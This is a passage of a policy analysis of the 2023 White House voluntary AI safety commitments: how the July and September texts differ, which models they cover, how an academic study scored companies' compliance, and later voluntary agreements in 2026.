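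But the same companies' documents also show unfinished work. Microsoft did not expect to complete its labels for AI-made images until the end of 2023. In the autumn it was still building the capacity to have outside experts test powerful models that it might train itself. Inflection already listed its product's known limitations, but Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) described its safety paper as still "forthcoming". These are the companies' own accounts, and they mostly concern one very large company, so they can't show how much the pledges changed across all seven. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) says the package "formalizes and expands" existing measures, and the companies' accounts fit that description a little better than the Times's.

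The evidence is stronger for another reading of "lowest common denominator", that the text contains only what all seven companies could accept. Meta published the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were wary of doing so, sometimes citing the danger of misuse. The July text has no rule on when a company may publish weights. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the seven had reached no consensus on this. They also found nothing in the text on how test results should affect a decision to release a model, such as a requirement to brief senior managers or to let outsiders test the final version.

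Information sharing is the best candidate for a real concession, because a company that tells its rivals about a weakness gives something away. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection said it would be good to have a culture in which companies were told of vulnerabilities confidentially about 60 days before the public. He evidently did not think such a culture existed yet. On the day of the announcement, Inflection promised to share key findings on risks with other companies and governments. That promise is firmer than the joint pledge, though Inflection called the deal only a "small but positive first step".

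The July text supports this view only in part. It commits the companies to a forum and common standards, but does not require them to disclose anything in particular or test one another's models. The companies may also have gained from the pledge. Ee and O'Brien noted that researchers had worried that antitrust law would limit cooperation on safety, and that White House approval might ease this worry. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not in it, so the four companies that had been at the May meeting were the quickest to act on this pledge.

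When the interviewer asked which commitments should become law, Suleyman said some should, but the measures he listed went well beyond the July text. He wanted audits of the size of each company's latest model, a framework to stop models from coaching people in making weapons, and a ban on using AI for electioneering. The July text has companies test whether their models can help people make weapons, but it does not forbid them to release a model that can. Bloomberg Government observed that companies only had to report risks such as bias, not eliminate them.

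There was also no agreement on how to check compliance. Axios found no metrics in the commitments, and the White House could not give a timeline for companies to report their progress or for outsiders to check it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Jeff Zients told Bloomberg that officials had to "figure out the next round of commitments" as the technology changed.

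### What Microsoft added

Microsoft's separate list shows what one company was willing to put in writing when it did not need six others to agree. Besides supporting licensing, a public register and customer checks, Microsoft promised to apply the NIST risk framework throughout the company and to attest to this in its customer contracts. It also promised to publish an annual report on how it governed AI and to give more academic researchers access to its models.

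Some items are more precise than their counterparts in the July text. Microsoft would have independent outside experts test any of its highly capable models "prior to release", and would write a safety plan before training one. It would encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, where applicable. If it used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure, it would build in "safety brakes" that could disengage or switch off the system when it behaved in unintended ways.

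The promises about future models were less of a burden on Microsoft than on OpenAI or Anthropic, since OpenAI supplied most of Microsoft's strongest models. For those, Microsoft would refer customers to OpenAI's test results. Microsoft also stood to gain from some of its requests to the government. It proposed that agencies buying AI for critical decisions should accept only suppliers that attested to following the NIST framework, as Microsoft was about to do. Its licensing plan covered data centres as well as models, and O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared this kind of regulation would favour companies that could afford to comply.

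## What changed when eight more companies signed in September, and what became of the pledges?

On 12 September 2023 Gina Raimondo and Jeff Zients convened a second group of companies at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI agreed to the eight pledges. Their businesses varied more than those of the first seven companies. Cohere and Stability AI built models, but Nvidia mainly designed chips, Scale AI prepared training data, and Palantir and Salesforce sold software to governments and businesses. Nvidia, Stability AI and Scale AI had already worked with the White House on the DEF CON test.

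The White House called the new round "an important bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming. Its summary of the pledges was almost the same as in July, and it did not mention that the full text had changed.

### The two texts compared

| Part of the text | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Opening page | Sets out companies' duties and the need for binding rules | Absent |
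| Subject | "AI technology" | Generative foundation models (large models that other products build on) |
| Scope clause | Models stronger than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and others as examples | Models stronger than the signing company's own most advanced one, with no examples |
| Roles | Nothing | Responsibilities differ by a company's role, and risk management depends on each system's capabilities |
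| Red-teaming | No mention of contracts | Consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations |
| Areas to test | All five | The same five, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
| Information sharing | No mention of contracts | The same qualification as for red-teaming |
| Pledges 3 to 8 | – | Same wording as in July |

The loss of the opening page is the least important change. In July the White House had used that page to call the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, but little was lost because the September announcement also promised an executive order and legislation.

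In the September text's qualification about privacy laws and contracts, only the reference to contracts is new in substance, because both texts already describe the pledges as consistent with existing law. A company that sells AI to businesses may have promised its customers to keep their data from outsiders, and it could cite that promise to limit what testers see or what it tells other developers. Since companies write many of these contracts themselves, they have some control over how much the exception covers.

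The added phrase is awkwardly placed. In the red-teaming pledge, it follows "understand that", so grammatically it qualifies what the companies understand about testing rather than how they test. In the information-sharing pledge, it qualifies the sentence on what a forum can do, which was already optional.

The phrase "where relevant" is a more substantial concession. It sensibly spares the maker of an image generator from testing whether its product can control machinery. But the company decides what is relevant, and it may not know whether a model has a dangerous ability until it has tested for it.

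### Which models the new clause covers

Suppose GPT-4, the strongest model on the market, scores 100 on a single scale of model power, though neither text provides such a scale. A company whose best model scores 50 then releases one that scores 65.

The July clause does not cover the new model, because 65 is below the industry frontier, but the September clause does, because 65 is above the company's own 50. The model-specific pledges, from red-teaming to public reports, would then apply to it.

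The same company could still do less under each of these duties than a July signatory would for a model in scope. If it sold the model as a tool for writing advertisements, it could argue that tests for help with weapons were irrelevant to that use. The revision loosened the duties but also widened coverage, so this company had some duties where the July version gave it none.

The wider scope has one gap, which the drafters probably did not intend. The July clause gives "currently released models" as its example of the frontier, while the September clause refers to the most advanced model a company has "produced". If a developer kept a model scoring 130 for its own use and released one scoring 110, when nothing else on the market scored above 100, the July text would cover the release but the September text, read literally, would not.

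The White House did not say in its announcement whether the first seven companies would adopt the amended text. If they kept the July version, Inflection could release a model weaker than GPT-4 with no duties attached, while Cohere would have to test and report on a comparable model if it was Cohere's best so far.

### Who asked for the changes?

No official or company has publicly explained the revision, so the only evidence of the reasons for each change is who benefited from it. The new scope clause benefited the White House. Under the July wording, most of the eight companies would have signed pledges that might never apply to any of their models, which critics could easily have pointed out. Companies had little apparent reason to ask for more duties, although some may have disliked a clause that listed rivals' products as the frontier.

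The other changes look like requests from the newcomers. The sentence on roles helps firms that mostly build on other companies' models, and the exception for contracts helps firms that handle business customers' data. The White House may have accepted more flexible duties in exchange for wider coverage. But government lawyers could also have added the qualifications themselves once they knew what kinds of company were joining.

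### The executive order and a sixteenth company

Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the results of their red-team tests. This requirement was legally binding and set a numerical threshold, whereas the July and September commitments were voluntary and described the models they covered only as "overall more powerful". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

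The pledges did not depend on the order, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that they "were not undone" by its revocation. The revocation did remove the closest federal candidate for the regulations that would have ended them. Their practical status was unclear. When FedScoop looked into this after the 2024 election, only a handful of companies would say publicly whether they were sticking to the pledges.

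Apple had joined by then. It signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features, and brought the total to 16.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out what became of the pledges. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the pledges.

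The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September ones 44.6%.

The gap between the two rounds probably has little to do with when companies signed. Large frontier developers publish more about safety, and they also happened to sign first. Six of the first seven companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six had the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, had lost Mustafa Suleyman and much of his staff to Microsoft in March 2024, and it scored 37%, below the September average.

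A company can also score low because it disclosed too little, even if it kept its promise. Only the pledge on public reports required companies to publish anything, so a company could have excellent security for its model weights and still score zero for keeping the details private. The pledge to protect weights had the lowest average score, which is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the table of scores.

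In several places the wording of the pledges largely determined the result:

- The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images. Many companies got these points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%.
- Every company met the promise to join a forum, since all of them belonged to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.
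- Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing pledge by publishing documents about its models. The researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, but the text does not settle which of them is right.
- Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations. The researchers gave the point even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse, because the text does not say how much protection is enough.

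The study also did not fully separate the July and September texts. One red-teaming indicator measured whether a company had covered all the listed risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. It used July's wording, which lacks "where relevant", so the September companies faced a slightly stricter test than the one they had agreed to. That indicator is worth about three percentage points, far too little to explain a gap of 24. Scoring each company on its flagship model was practical but created a larger problem. The July clause called for no red-teaming or reports on a flagship that never exceeded the industry frontier.

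An earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had relied on the companies' own answers. She contacted the first seven on the anniversary of the July announcement, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting. Neither check could show how the companies would have behaved without the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publish a report after six months showing what they had done and whether it was new.

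In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies about the White House pledges and a separate accord on AI and elections, which 27 companies had signed in Munich that February. It planned to assess both, but its published review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), grades companies only on the Munich accord. Twelve of the 27 companies answered the request. Across that request and two earlier chances to report, companies addressed an average of 66% of their commitments. The reviewers took the companies' claims as true and judged them more strictly where the accord used binding language than where it used phrases like "this might include" (Brennan Center, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). The review is therefore useful evidence about voluntary pledges in general,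 but it doesn't directly assess whether companies kept their White House pledges.

The replies it collected do cover the White House pledges. Google addressed the pledges by number. On protecting model weights, it wrote that it trained and stored its models on its own infrastructure, where it could apply its security framework, but it did not mention insiders. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described red-teaming and invisible watermarks in detail. On security, she wrote about encrypting customers' data, which is different from protecting model weights. Both answers plausibly describe real work, but an outsider could verify little of either.

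### Two negotiations in 2026

The Trump administration also used voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing advanced models. Companies that chose to take part would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order followed months of infighting between the Commerce Department, national security officials and aides close to the industry, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), and an earlier draft had a much longer review period.

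The drafting began with a few companies, as in 2023. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans around the end of April. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director later sent the same three companies a draft, and they reportedly submitted joint edits. Politico described a similar process in Bruce Reed's office in 2023, although nobody has reported joint edits to the 2023 document.

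The White House then kept the finished framework private. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People familiar with the plans told Semafor that even the companies that had commented on the draft had not seen the final details before a briefing on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms also attended, and quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start.

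Secrecy also makes the scope harder to examine. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the framework said it covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define that term. The July 2023 text was similarly unclear about "current industry frontier", but anyone could read and criticise that clause, and the White House replaced it within eight weeks.

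Unlike the 2023 commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, began as a company executive's draft. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom the White House had left out of its first meeting in May 2023. He discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to Politico's sources, as summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, attended the lunch but did not sign the accord.

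Trump published the accord the same day. It calls for developers of frontier models to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The 2023 texts have no equivalent of the auditor, and Wang and colleagues had identified the lack of any way to monitor compliance as the main flaw in those texts. But the auditor reports to the company's board, not to the public, and the accord as signed had no penalties or timetable. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

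Reporters established within a day who had drafted the accord. Gold had three sources, and Politico had five. Politico published its one sentence on the drafting of the 2023 pledges more than three months after the July announcement.
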